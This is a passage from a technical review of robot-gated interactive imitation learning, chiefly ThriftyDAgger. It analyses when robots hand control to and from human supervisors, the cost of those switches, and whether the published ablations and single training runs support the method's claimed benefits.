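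### Two conditions for leaving

The robot regains control if:

‖π_r(s) − π_h(s)‖² < δ_r and Risk(s) < β_r

The first condition compares the action discrepancy with a threshold, δ_r, which is the mean discrepancy over the states in the supervisor's data after the policy has trained on that data. The risk threshold, β_r, is the median risk of the states the robot has visited.

Either signal is enough to start an intervention, but ending one requires both low risk and a small discrepancy between the robot's action and the supervisor's. The robot asks for help when there is at least one reason to distrust it, so it should take over again only when no reason is left. Hoque and colleagues use each condition to compensate for the other's weaknesses. Low risk means that the robot can probably finish the task, but the Q-function may be wrong in an unfamiliar state. A small discrepancy suggests that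 the state is familiar, so the risk estimate can be trusted. Suppose the Q-function wrongly gives the slipped ring a 95% chance of success. The risk condition is then met immediately, but the robot's action probably still differs from the supervisor's, so the supervisor stays in control.

The decision to hand control back doesn't use ensemble variance, because the supervisor's actions can now be compared with the robot's. This comparison also catches cases where all five networks agree on the wrong action.

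The discrepancy condition can be lenient because its threshold is a mean, which a few large values can pull up. If the discrepancy is 0.01 in nine states and 0.51 in a tenth, the mean is 0.06, and nine of the ten states fall below it. Agreement on one action is also weak evidence of safety, as Menda and colleagues found with their pendulum, so handing control back safely depends heavily on the risk condition.

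With a human supervisor, the discrepancy condition can also be too strict. In *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) argue that the discrepancy is a noisy measure because people choose different actions in the same state. If the supervisor carries the ring around an obstacle on the left and the robot would have gone right, the discrepancy stays high even though the robot needs no help. The supervisor's action may not even be better than the robot's. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people corrected simulated robots, and based on estimates of each action's value, the human's action was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

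### Why the thresholds differ

A thermostat that switched the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20 degrees would keep clicking on and off. Most thermostats avoid this by switching on at, say, 19 degrees and off at 21. Engineers call this hysteresis, and the range between the two settings is the hysteresis band.

ThriftyDAgger has such a band for risk. With a request rate of 1%, the robot asks for help when its risk is among the highest 1% of recorded values, and it regains control only when its risk falls below the median. The other 49% of recorded states lie in the band, where whoever has control keeps it. Hoque and colleagues note that users can shorten or lengthen interventions by replacing the median with another quantile.

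The median also shifts as the robot learns. If an early policy usually fails, the median risk might be 0.6, and the robot could regain control while still more likely to fail than succeed. After many successful attempts, the median might be 0.05, which makes the same rule much stricter.

Novelty has no band of this kind, because the gate switches control to the supervisor based on variance and back to the robot based on discrepancy. The robot could regain control because its action matches the supervisor's, then request help again at the next step because the five networks' predictions still differ.

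### One intervention, step by step

The following example uses invented values. The entry thresholds are 0.04 for novelty and 0.62 for risk, and the exit thresholds are 0.05 for discrepancy and 0.20 for risk. The robot has carried the ring to the cylinder but is holding it slightly off centre.

| Step | Who acts | Novelty | Risk | Discrepancy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Robot | 0.01 | 0.45 | Unknown | Both signals are below the entry thresholds, so the robot continues |
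| 81 | Supervisor | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.30 | Risk is above 0.62, so the robot asks for help and the supervisor lifts the ring |
| 82 | Supervisor | Not used | 0.58 | 0.04 | The actions agree, but risk is too high to leave |
| 83 | Supervisor | Not used | 0.31 | 0.09 | Neither exit condition holds |
| 84 | Supervisor | Not used | 0.17 | 0.08 | Risk is low enough, but the actions differ |
| 85 | Supervisor | Not used | 0.12 | 0.02 | Both exit conditions hold, so the robot acts next |
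| 86 | Robot | 0.01 | 0.10 | Unknown | The robot lowers the ring |

The supervisor takes five actions, and the algorithm stores each as an online label. The band keeps the gate from giving control back too early. At step 82, the risk has fallen below 0.62, so a gate with a single risk threshold would give control back while the ring was barely clear of the cylinder. The policy would probably push down again, the risk would rise above 0.62, and the supervisor would have to return after a step or two.

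### Where the asymmetric rule comes from

ThriftyDAgger borrowed the idea of a stricter exit condition from LazyDAgger. LazyDAgger uses the measured discrepancy instead of SafeDAgger's classifier to decide when to end an intervention, and it allows a lower threshold for ending one. It also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions so that the data covers a wider range of states.

On three simulated walking and running robots, Hoque and colleagues set LazyDAgger's exit threshold to between a tenth and a half of its entry threshold. LazyDAgger then switched control 46% to 79% less often than SafeDAgger. When they used the classifier's prediction to end interventions instead, the learned policy did worse on two robots and about equally well on the third. This test doesn't separate the effect of the measured discrepancy from the effect of the lower threshold, because returning to the classifier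 removed both.

An experiment with a real robot comes closer to separating them. The robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. A person could help, but the robot received no further training. It succeeded in two of ten trials with SafeDAgger's rule and eight of ten with LazyDAgger's. Hoque and colleagues had set LazyDAgger's two thresholds to the same value for this task, so there was no band, and the improvement therefore seems to come from measuring the discrepancy. SafeDAgger's classifier handed control back after an average of 1.3 actions, compared with 4.1 for LazyDAgger. Five of the SafeDAgger trials ran out of actions before the cloth was folded.

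### How long interventions last

ThriftyDAgger's interventions are much longer. The average length for peg insertion is the number of online labels (the supervisor's total minus the 2,687 initial state-action pairs) divided by the number of interventions.

| Method | Interventions | Online labels | Labels per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 60 | 2,555 | 43 |
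| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 87 | 936 | 11 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 12 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 14 |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 5 |

The risk condition accounts for most of the interventions' length. Without it, interventions were about as long as LazyDAgger's, which also end based on discrepancy. The full method collected over four times as many labels as the version without risk, so the two policies learned from very different amounts of data.

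The median may be an especially strict threshold in this task. Risk should drop once the ring is safely in the gripper, so the lower half of the recorded values may come largely from states after the grasp. An intervention that began before the grasp would then continue until the supervisor had picked up the ring, even if the robot could have approached it well on its own. Some interventions may also have lasted until the ring was on the cylinder, in which case the exit criterion never took effect.

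The same pattern appeared when the simulated arm stacked one block on another. Interventions averaged 27 actions with the full method, 52 without the novelty signal and 8 without the risk signal. When a real robot routed a cable, interventions with the full method averaged 13 actions, not much longer than the 10 the person chose to take with HG-DAgger.

Interventions also became shorter after training. They averaged 16 actions in the 20 peg-insertion trials where the trained robot could still request help, close to HG-DAgger's 15. This is presumably because a better policy's actions match the supervisor's sooner and the robot needs less help to reach a safe state.

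### How expensive must an interruption be?

Long interventions take up the supervisor's time, but they can also save interruptions. Hoque and colleagues express this trade-off as the supervisor's burden:

B = C · (L + I)

C is the expected number of context switches per episode, counting only switches from robot to supervisor. I is the expected number of actions per intervention. L is the total delay, in time steps, caused by switching in both directions. It includes the time needed to stop other work, take the controls, understand what the robot is doing, and later hand control back.

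Suppose a person gives the robot 20 actions of help, and each intervention adds a total of L steps for switching. Ten interventions of two actions each take 10L + 20 steps, while two interventions of ten actions each take 2L + 20. With L = 10, these come to 120 and 40 steps, but with L = 0, both take 20.

ThriftyDAgger's longer interventions involve more actions in total, so they pay off only if L is large enough. In successful training episodes, the supervisor made the following contributions on average:

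| Method | Interventions per episode | Supervisor actions per episode | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 0.88L + 43.6 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 3.89L + 19.8 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 1.49L + 20.3 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 1.46L + 13.2 |

Setting ThriftyDAgger's burden equal to SafeDAgger's gives the break-even point:

0.88L + 43.6 = 3.89L + 19.8

L = 23.8 / 3.01 ≈ 8

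ThriftyDAgger therefore takes less of the person's time than SafeDAgger only if each switch takes longer than about 8 steps. The same calculation gives about 38 steps for HG-DAgger and 52 for LazyDAgger. People in the user study described below took roughly two seconds per action, which would make these delays about 16, 76 and 105 seconds. A switch may take less than 16 seconds for someone at a desk who only has to change windows, but it could easily take two minutes for someone who has to walk across a warehouse.

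These averages cover only successful episodes. Hoque and colleagues left out failures because a failed episode runs to the action limit and would inflate the counts of the less successful methods. But the supervisor spends time on failed episodes too, so the next table repeats the calculation with totals for the whole training run, and then with those totals divided by the number of successful episodes.

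| Compared with | Successful episodes only | Whole run | Whole run, per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 8 steps | 10 steps | 4 steps |
| HG-DAgger | 38 steps | 61 steps | 88 steps |
| LazyDAgger | 52 steps | Never | 25 steps |

Over the whole run, ThriftyDAgger required more supervisor effort than LazyDAgger, however interventions and actions are weighted, because it had two more interventions and four times as many supervisor actions. But ThriftyDAgger's robot and supervisor together completed 76 episodes, compared with 37 for LazyDAgger. If the aim is to get rings onto cylinders while the robot learns, effort per completed episode is a fairer measure than total effort. The comparison with SafeDAgger is similar on both measures, but the comparison with LazyDAgger depends heavily on which one is used.

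The formula also understates HG-DAgger's burden because it omits the time the person spends watching. In successful episodes, the robot acted for 97 steps on average while the person watched. If each watched step counted as much as an action, HG-DAgger's burden would be at least 117 steps per episode, before counting any switches. Even if a person who is already watching could take over instantly, ThriftyDAgger would still impose a smaller burden as long as a switch took under about 84 steps.

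Counting actions may also understate how hard interventions are. *Q-OIL* compared the length of each intervention and each demonstration with the shortest way of doing the same thing, and interventions were less efficient than demonstrations for all eight participants. Someone who takes over has to start from wherever the robot has ended up, which may be an awkward position.

### Ten people and three robots

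Hoque and colleagues also tested the burden of interruptions directly. Ten people aged 18 to 37 each supervised three simulated robots doing peg insertion. With the three robot-gated methods, they played a memory game, turning over cards to find matching pairs, until a chime told them that a robot needed help. They switched screens and helped each waiting robot in turn before returning to the game. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots, decided when to step in, and didn't play the game. Each session lasted 350 time steps, and each person tried all four methods in random order.

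| Average per session | ThriftyDAgger | LazyDAgger | SafeDAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 7.9 | 10.0 | 22.1 | 10.6 |
| Human actions | 179 | 220 | 234 | 198 |
| Rings placed | 9.2 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Matching pairs found | 33.0 | 20.9 | 17.7 | No game |
| Seconds spent steering robots | 365 | 415 | 448 | 533 |
| Length of session in seconds | 626 | 610 | 613 | 793 |

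ThriftyDAgger had the fewest interventions and the fewest human actions in the study, so its burden was the lowest whatever the switching delay. It did worse in the training run, where it required far more supervisor actions than the other methods. In the study, its interventions averaged 23 actions, about the same as LazyDAgger's 22. One possible reason is that Hoque and colleagues doubled the size of each movement for the study, which shortened the attempts and left fewer actions for a long intervention to cover.

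People found 58% more pairs with ThriftyDAgger than with LazyDAgger, but much of this came from having more time to play. They had about 260 seconds when they weren't steering with ThriftyDAgger and 194 with LazyDAgger, or 34% more. They also found pairs about 18% faster, at 7.6 per minute instead of 6.5. With SafeDAgger, the rate was about 6.4 per minute, nearly the same as with LazyDAgger, despite more than twice as many interruptions. This suggests that each interruption did little harm to people's play, though a memory game may be easier to resume than writing a research paper, one of the tasks it was meant to represent.

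After trying all four methods, participants rated each for mental demand and frustration on a five-point scale. ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger received similar ratings, both better than those for SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. Participants complained that SafeDAgger kept requesting help in very similar states and that they made little progress in the game. With HG-DAgger, they found it hard to keep track of three robots at once.

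The study is small, and it can't show how much of the benefit came from the exit criterion, because the methods also differed in when they requested help. It also didn't measure the switching delay. Participants were told to respond to the chime immediately and were already sitting at the screen. A real supervisor might finish a sentence first or be in another room.

### Setting a minimum length

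A simpler way to prevent rapid switching is to make every intervention last a minimum time. In Fleet-DAgger, a person who starts steering a robot stays with it for at least a set number of steps. After that, the person stays only if the robot still has a high enough priority for help.

Hoque and colleagues tested minimum intervention lengths of 1, 5, 20, 50, 100 and 500 steps, with ten trained programs supervising 100 simulated robots. A minimum of 5 steps gave the highest return on human effort. With a minimum of 1, supervisors handed control back too early, and with 20 or more, they spent time on robots that no longer needed help while others sat idle waiting for a reset. Very long minimums also reduced the number of tasks the fleet completed.

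Hoque and colleagues suggest that long interventions may also provide worse training data. After the first few corrections, the supervisor has brought the robot back to familiar states, and the rest of the intervention resembles an ordinary demonstration. This is a possible objection to ThriftyDAgger's 49-action interventions, since many of their labels may cover parts of the task already in the initial demonstrations.

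The best minimum intervention length probably depends on how quickly supervisors can switch between robots. Fleet-DAgger's simulation assumed they could do so instantly, which favours short interventions. If each switch took 20 steps, a supervisor making five-step interventions would spend most of their time switching, and a longer minimum would probably work better.

Biré and colleagues' method, RND-DAgger, uses a different kind of minimum. It measures novelty the way FIPER's observation score does, and the robot regains control only after the state has been familiar for W consecutive steps. Unlike a fixed minimum, this rule keeps the supervisor in control longer when a recovery is difficult. It also doesn't compare the supervisor's actions with the robot's, so an unusual style doesn't prolong the intervention. But it doesn't estimate risk. A ring just above the cylinder looks familiar,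 so the robot could regain control there after W steps even if it jams the ring every time.

### Agreement alone, or the rest of the episode

AIM, the gate from *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, keeps only one of ThriftyDAgger's exit conditions. The robot regains control as soon as the discrepancy is no higher than its mean over the supervisor's data. In the worked example, this would happen after step 82, where the two actions agreed but the risk was still 0.58. AIM might trigger another intervention soon afterwards if its learned signal was still high, but the supervisor would have to switch twice.

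The paper justifies the rule by citing earlier work that guarantees good performance if the threshold is small enough. But a mean isn't necessarily small, and according to the pseudocode, AIM computes it only once, after the first one or two episodes, when the policy is still poor. The supervisors in AIM's experiments were trained programs, so the experiments couldn't show how much extra switches would burden a person. The paper also used the same exit threshold for ThriftyDAgger and lists no risk condition for returning control, so its version of ThriftyDAgger may have had much shorter interventions than the original.

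At the other extreme, Reward-DAgger leaves the supervisor in control for the rest of the episode once its gate triggers. Li and colleagues took this rule from Diff-DAgger, by Lee and colleagues. The rule limits interruptions to one per episode and prevents control from returning too early. It also suits a gate that reacts to failures, because a progress estimate that has just fallen may take a while to show that the robot has recovered.

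A supervisor who keeps control until the episode ends also has to do the parts the robot could have done itself. If the robot drops a block early on, the person who picks it up must also carry it across the table and put it down. Li and colleagues measure human effort by the share of episodes in which the supervisor steps in, so an intervention that lasts most of an episode counts the same as one that lasts a few seconds. This measure is reasonable when switching is the main burden, but it doesn't account for the extra work when a gate triggers early and leaves most of the task to the person.

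### Handing back gradually

A handover can go wrong even when its timing is right. Many recent policies plan several actions ahead, and a plan made before an intervention is based on a position the robot has since left. In *I3L* (2026), a person decides when to return control to a real robot arm. The system discards any unfinished plan when the person takes over and again when they return control. The arm then stays still until the policy has produced a new plan from the corrected position.

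Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, avoid the abrupt handover by combining the two sets of actions while the person is intervening:

action = (1 − α) · human action + α · robot action

The robot's share, α, is larger when its action points in the same direction as the person's and when the observation resembles its training data. These checks are similar to ThriftyDAgger's discrepancy and novelty tests, but they shift control by degrees. The person can always take a larger share by pushing harder on the controls, and still decides when to start and stop.

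Smith and colleagues compared this blending method with HG-DAgger, in which the person has full control during an intervention. The jump in the robot's action at the start and end of interventions was 57% smaller with blending. When two of the researchers supplied the corrections, the trained robot's success rate was at least 30 percentage points higher on both real-world tasks, putting a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds into a bag. In a study with 14 novices, blending made data collection faster, but the researchers found no difference in how the novices rated the experience. With either method, the policies improved less from the novices' corrections than from the researchers'. Blending could shorten the work within each intervention, but the supervisor would still have to watch for when the robot needs help.

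## Did using both signals raise autonomous success in the original experiments?

Hoque and colleagues measured the autonomous success rate, the share of trials that the trained robot completes with no help available. They also tested two ablations, versions of ThriftyDAgger with either the novelty or the risk signal removed. In peg insertion, the robot trained with both signals succeeded in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 49 for each ablation.

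Hoque and colleagues conclude that both signals are critical. But the full method also collected much more training data than either ablation, and each result seems to come from a single training run.

### Peg insertion

All the interactive methods started from the same 30 demonstrations and ran for 10,000 steps. ThriftyDAgger and its ablations had a target request rate of 1%. Hoque and colleagues then tested each trained policy alone in 100 trials. In 20 more trials, they let the person intervene again under each method's own rules. The share of these trials completed is the intervention-aided success rate.

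| Method | Successes alone (of 100) | Successes with help (of 20) | Interventions in those 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 27 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 12 | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 | 30 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 23 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 30 |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 81 |
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | Not tested | Not tested |

ThriftyDAgger did better than HG-DAgger, in which a person who knew the task chose when to step in. Hoque and colleagues take this as evidence that the robot's requests were as informative as the person's choices.

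Hoque and colleagues also write that every interactive method substantially outperformed behaviour cloning, but SafeDAgger only matched it. Its threshold may partly explain this. They tuned LazyDAgger's thresholds, but for SafeDAgger they used the value that Zhang and Cho had recommended after their driving experiments. A threshold chosen for peg insertion might have worked better.

### When the trained robot could still ask

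The success rate with help depends on both the policy and the gate. SafeDAgger's policy was no better than the cloned one, but its gate called the person 81 times, and 17 of the 20 trials succeeded. A rough way to separate the two is to estimate what share of the expected failures the help prevented:

share prevented = (success with help − success alone) / (1 − success alone)

The version without novelty prevented (0.60 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 22%, of these failures. The version without risk prevented (0.90 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 80%, and the full method prevented all of them.

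The gate that used only risk missed many failures, while the gate that used only novelty missed few. This is surprising if risk is meant to catch the bottleneck failures that novelty overlooks. A possible explanation is that, as Römer and colleagues' results suggest, a failing robot soon reaches unfamiliar states, where novelty is high and the risk estimate may be wrong.

Some trials may have failed for reasons other than a missing request. The published averages imply that about eight of the risk-only gate's 12 requests came during its eight failed trials. In at least some of those trials, the person helped, but too late or too briefly. The version without risk made about five of its 30 requests during its two failed trials, so it may have failed because it returned control too early.

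Twenty trials are also very few. If two systems were equally reliable, a gap as large as 12 versus 20 successes would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000, but a gap of 18 versus 20 could easily be luck. Gao and colleagues calculate that even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%.

### Block stacking and cable routing

Hoque and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second simulated task, in which the arm had to stack one cube on another. Both cubes started in random positions, so the robot could not learn a fixed place to put the first one. The design was otherwise the same, with 30 initial demonstrations, 10,000 steps and 100 test trials.

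The full method succeeded in 52 trials, compared with 31 without the risk signal and eight without the novelty signal. HG-DAgger succeeded slightly more often, in 56. LazyDAgger succeeded in 40, SafeDAgger in three and behaviour cloning in five, even though behaviour cloning had 60 demonstrations.

The version without novelty had already performed poorly during training, when the robot and supervisor together completed only 23 of 69 episodes, compared with 111 of 120 for the full method. The robot requested help 37 times in 8,078 steps of its own control, or 0.46%, less than half the target rate. Successful episodes averaged 0.65 requests, or about 15 in total, which leaves 22 for the 46 failed episodes. At least 24 episodes must therefore have failed without any request.

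The threshold rule may have contributed to this, since a robot that is often stuck ends up with a high risk threshold. The ablation therefore shows that risk alone did badly with a threshold set this way. The risk estimates might still have ranked the states reasonably well, in which case a lower threshold would have helped.

In the third experiment, a real surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs. Training started from 25 demonstrations and ran for 1,500 steps. Without human help, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, HG-DAgger in 10 and behaviour cloning in none. With help available, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded in all 15.

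Unlike in the simulated tasks, the cloned policy received no extra demonstrations to make up for the corrections, so its score of zero is less informative. Hoque and colleagues also ran no ablations on this task, so the result cannot show whether the robot needed both signals, but it does show that the method can work from images on a physical robot.

ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger collected similar numbers of online labels (347 and 301), so the comparison between them is fairly even in that respect. But two extra successes in 15 trials are weak evidence. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about two experiments out of three. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) repeatedly tested trained policies on a low-cost physical arm and found that the same policy's results differed by an average of two successes in ten.

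Some trials that count as complete failures in the success rate were also close to succeeding. In one of ThriftyDAgger's failed trials on Hoque and colleagues' project page, the robot stalls at the second peg, gets free and passes all four pegs, but runs out of time before reaching the final position. In a failed trial with HG-DAgger, the robot bumps into the last peg and then goes the wrong way.

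### Four times as many labels

In both simulated tasks, the full method gave its policy much more training data. The table shows the totals from the paper's appendix minus the initial demonstrations, which leaves the online labels or, for behaviour cloning, the extra demonstration data.

| Method | Peg insertion: added labels | Successes (of 100) | Block stacking: added labels | Successes (of 100) |
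|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 6,840 − 2,687 = 4,153 | 73 | 5,873 − 1,677 = 4,196 | 52 |
| Without novelty | 5,242 − 2,687 = 2,555 | 49 | 3,599 − 1,677 = 1,922 | 8 |
| Without risk | 3,623 − 2,687 = 936 | 49 | 2,518 − 1,677 = 841 | 31 |
| HG-DAgger | 4,392 − 2,687 = 1,705 | 57 | 4,535 − 1,677 = 2,858 | 56 |
| LazyDAgger | 3,683 − 2,687 = 996 | 48 | 2,940 − 1,677 = 1,263 | 40 |
| SafeDAgger | 4,227 − 2,687 = 1,540 | 24 | 4,387 − 1,677 = 2,710 | 3 |
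| Behaviour cloning | 4,004 − 2,687 = 1,317 | 24 | 3,532 − 1,677 = 1,855 | 5 |

In block stacking, the full method collected five times as many online labels as the version without risk, an even wider gap than in peg insertion. It also collected more labels than the version without novelty, about 1.6 times as many in peg insertion and 2.2 times as many in block stacking. More data usually produces a better policy, so the full method might have performed better simply because the person provided more labels.

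An experiment on a similar task suggests how large this effect could be. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used behavior cloning to train policies to place a square nut on a rod, a task from the same simulator as peg insertion. The policies succeeded in 33% of trials with 36 demonstrations, 70% with 90 and 88% with 180. The last two figures come from one training run each.

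ThriftyDAgger's policy for peg insertion learned from 1.9 times as much data, including the initial demonstrations, as the policy trained without the risk signal. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, doubling the data from 90 to 180 demonstrations added 18 points, and increasing it 2.5 times, from 36 to 90, added 37. Extra data alone might therefore explain the 24-point gap in peg insertion. The comparison is loose because Guo and colleagues used a different kind of policy and complete demonstrations instead of corrections, but many of the labels from ThriftyDAgger's long interventions probably resemble ordinary demonstrations.

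The number of online labels cannot fully explain these results, though. In block stacking, the version without novelty had more than twice as many labels as the version without risk, but it succeeded in only eight trials, compared with 31 for the version without risk. In peg insertion, it had 2.7 times as many labels, and the two versions did equally well. SafeDAgger had more labels than LazyDAgger in both tasks and did much worse in both.

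In peg insertion, behaviour cloning received 15 extra demonstrations, which added 1,317 labels, and its policy succeeded in 24 trials. ThriftyDAgger without the risk signal added only 936 labels, and its policy succeeded in 49 trials. Corrections in the states the robot actually reached evidently helped more than further demonstrations.

Success seems to depend on which situations the labels cover. In block stacking, the version without novelty collected 1,922 labels in 37 interventions, while the version without risk collected 841 in 109. Successive states within an intervention are similar, so 109 short corrections may cover more kinds of trouble than 37 long ones. Frequent interventions alone were not enough for SafeDAgger, whose 574 interventions averaged fewer than five actions each and may have been too short to show the robot how to recover.

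HG-DAgger's results are another reason to doubt that ThriftyDAgger used its labels efficiently. In block stacking, HG-DAgger did about as well as ThriftyDAgger with two-thirds as many online labels. In peg insertion, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 16 more trials than HG-DAgger but used 2.4 times as many labels.

None of these comparisons shows how the full method would have done against its own ablations with equal numbers of labels. Hoque and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps, which is a sensible way to compare complete systems over the same amount of robot time. But this does not show whether the second signal made each of the person's actions more useful or mainly led the person to take more of them.

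### What removing risk removes

ThriftyDAgger uses risk both to start and to end interventions. Hoque and colleagues describe the ablation as not using risk "to regulate context switches", which suggests that they removed it from both decisions. The peg insertion results support this reading, because removing risk cut the average intervention from 49 actions to 11, while the number of interventions hardly changed. If the person had still needed to wait for a low risk estimate before returning control, the interventions would probably have stayed long.

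The drop from 73 successes to 49 therefore has at least two possible causes:

- Without risk as a reason to ask, the robot may have missed requests at bottlenecks, such as when the ring was just above the cylinder.
- Without risk as a condition for returning control, the person may have stopped too early, before showing how to finish the difficult part.

The similar number of interventions in peg insertion suggests that the second cause is important, but it does not rule out the first, because the interventions could have started in different places. Without risk requests, a robot in trouble may trigger a novelty request later, so the count could stay the same while the corrections came too late to cover the bottleneck. In block stacking, the number of interventions also fell, from 153 to 109.

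LazyDAgger's simulated tests showed that an exit rule can affect what the robot learns. But Balakrishna (2022), in *Scalable Supervision for Safe and Efficient Online Robot Learning*, reports that the version with SafeDAgger's exit rule also collected fewer supervisor actions than the full method, so the amount of data is another possible explanation there too.

The published experiments do not test the two uses of risk separately. Doing so would have required one version that used risk only to decide when to return control and another that used it only to decide when to ask for help. The results support using risk somewhere in the gate, but they give no direct evidence that risk is a useful reason to ask for help, which is its main role in ThriftyDAgger's design.

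The other ablation, which removed novelty, is less clear because its description doesn't specify whether it kept the action discrepancy condition for returning control.

### One training run per method

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way for a success rate near 50% measured over 100 trials. The margin for the difference between two policies is wider, about 13 points. By this measure, both gaps between ThriftyDAgger and its ablations in peg insertion are too large to be explained by chance in the test trials. Gao and colleagues note that reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, so smaller gaps in these experiments are weak evidence of a real difference between policies.

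But these margins apply only to the networks that Hoque and colleagues trained. Retraining each method would have changed the networks' random initial weights, the ring's starting positions and the person's corrections. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), which trains robots over repeated rounds, likewise notes that an interval based on one policy's trials does not measure how much policies differ between training runs.

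ThriftyDAgger's results appear to come from one run per method. For every interactive method, the online labels and robot actions add up to exactly 10,000 in the simulated tasks and 1,500 in cable routing, and Hoque and colleagues mention no repeated training. They averaged three runs for LazyDAgger's simulated walking and running tasks, but Balakrishna's dissertation explains that the supervisor there was a trained program, which made the runs easy to repeat. In ThriftyDAgger's peg insertion task, a person supplied almost 12,000 actions across the six interactive methods. Repeating them all once would take nearly seven hours at the roughly two seconds per action seen in the user study.

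Guo and colleagues' nut task gives a rough idea of how much the results might have changed. They trained 24 pairs of policies, using a different set of 100 demonstrations for each policy in a pair, and tested every policy from the same 100 starting states. The average difference within a pair was 5 points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 9. With 24 pairs, that interval implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 10 points. Chance in the test trials alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 7, so training added roughly as much variation as testing did.

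The table below applies this figure to the main comparisons. The third and last columns give approximate 95% intervals. Those in the third column account only for chance variation between trials, while those in the last are based on an assumed standard deviation of 10 points for differences between single runs.

| ThriftyDAgger compared with | Difference in points | Trials only | Trials and training |
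|---|---|---|---|
| Either ablation, peg insertion | 24 | 11 to 37 | 4 to 44 |
| HG-DAgger, peg insertion | 16 | 3 to 29 | −4 to 36 |
| Version without novelty, block stacking | 44 | 33 to 55 | 24 to 64 |
| Version without risk, block stacking | 21 | 8 to 34 | 1 to 41 |
| LazyDAgger, block stacking | 12 | −2 to 26 | −8 to 32 |
| HG-DAgger, block stacking | −4 | −18 to 10 | −24 to 16 |

With this allowance, the full method still has an advantage over both ablations, though only barely over the version without risk in block stacking. It also did better in all four comparisons with its ablations, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Its advantage over HG-DAgger in peg insertion is much less certain, and HG-DAgger did slightly better in block stacking. These experiments therefore don't yet establish that the robot chooses its interventions better than a person does.

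Variation between training runs may be smaller than assumed in the table. In *HIVE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of visual networks for robots, four policies trained three times each had standard deviations of only 0.2 to 1.7 points. But each score is an average over twelve tasks, which smooths out variation on individual tasks. On a single task, *SPIRE* (2024) reports a standard deviation of 5.5 points over five runs of behaviour cloning, even with an average success rate of 92%. Two runs with that much variation would differ by about 8 points, which is close to Guo and colleagues' figure for training and testing together.

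*Effective Tuning Strategies for Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2024) reports a more dramatic but less informative result. It trained a policy ten times and found an average gap of about 30 points between the best and worst results on each task. But each result came from only 25 trials. With a true success rate of around 31%, the paper's average, chance alone would produce a gap of about 28 points between the best and worst of ten such tests.

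All these figures come from training on previously collected data. In interactive learning, the policy also influences which data comes next. If the robot happens to drop the ring often under an early policy, the person spends more time showing it how to recover, and the next policy learns from different corrections. Results could therefore vary more across repeated runs of ThriftyDAgger than across repeated runs of behaviour cloning, and the intervals in the last column may still be too narrow.

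## Have later comparisons confirmed the benefit?

The original experiments could not show whether the second signal improved the policy, because the full method also collected far more labels and each result seems to come from one training run. A better test would remove one signal, keep the amount of supervision equal, repeat the training several times and then test each policy on its own. No later study found for this report does all of this, but several do part of it.

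### A hundred robots and ten programs

In Fleet-DAgger, Hoque and colleagues compared rules for sharing ten supervisors, which were trained programs, among 100 simulated robots. Each rule ranked the robots at every step to decide which ones got help. Training lasted 10,000 steps, with three runs per rule. The robots then worked for another 10,000 steps with no help except a reset after a failure such as a fall.

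One rule ranked robots by ensemble variance, as in EnsembleDAgger. Another, adapted from ThriftyDAgger, added goal risk, the estimated probability of not reaching the goal, and ran only on the task where a robot hand handles a cube. These are the averages for that task after training:

| Rule used in training | Successes | Cubes dropped | Successes as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 70 | 523 | 12% |
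| Uncertainty | 3,032 | 1,765 | 63% |
| Uncertainty and goal risk | 4,296 | 1,398 | 75% |
| C.U.R. | 6,033 | 2,344 | 72% |
| Random | 7,360 | 2,954 | 71% |
| Supervisor program | 21,609 | 1,202 | 95% |

Adding goal risk to uncertainty raised successes by 42% and cut drops by 21%. The gap was 1,264 successes, while the standard deviations between training runs were 191 and 162, so chance is unlikely to explain it. This is the best evidence since the original paper that a second signal can produce a better policy.

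Hoque and colleagues set the random rule to use as much supervisor time as C.U.R. on average, and gave behaviour cloning enough extra demonstrations to match that time. They describe no such matching for the other two rules, so the one with goal risk may simply have received more help.

Unlike ThriftyDAgger, the rule also puts both signals on a common scale and adds them, because the fleet needs a single ranking. A robot in a very novel state can therefore lose priority for human help if its estimated risk is low, which ThriftyDAgger's "either" rule is meant to prevent.

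### Why did random requests win?

The random rule produced the most successes on the hand task, 22% more than C.U.R. with about the same supervisor time. Hoque and colleagues don't explain this directly, but they say 10,000 steps were too few to learn such a hard task well, since C.U.R.'s policy achieved only 28% as many successes as the supervisor program.

One possible explanation is that if a policy is poor almost everywhere, nearly any correction improves it, and random requests spread corrections over all the states the robots commonly visit. A rule that requests help in unusual states may concentrate corrections on situations that matter less.

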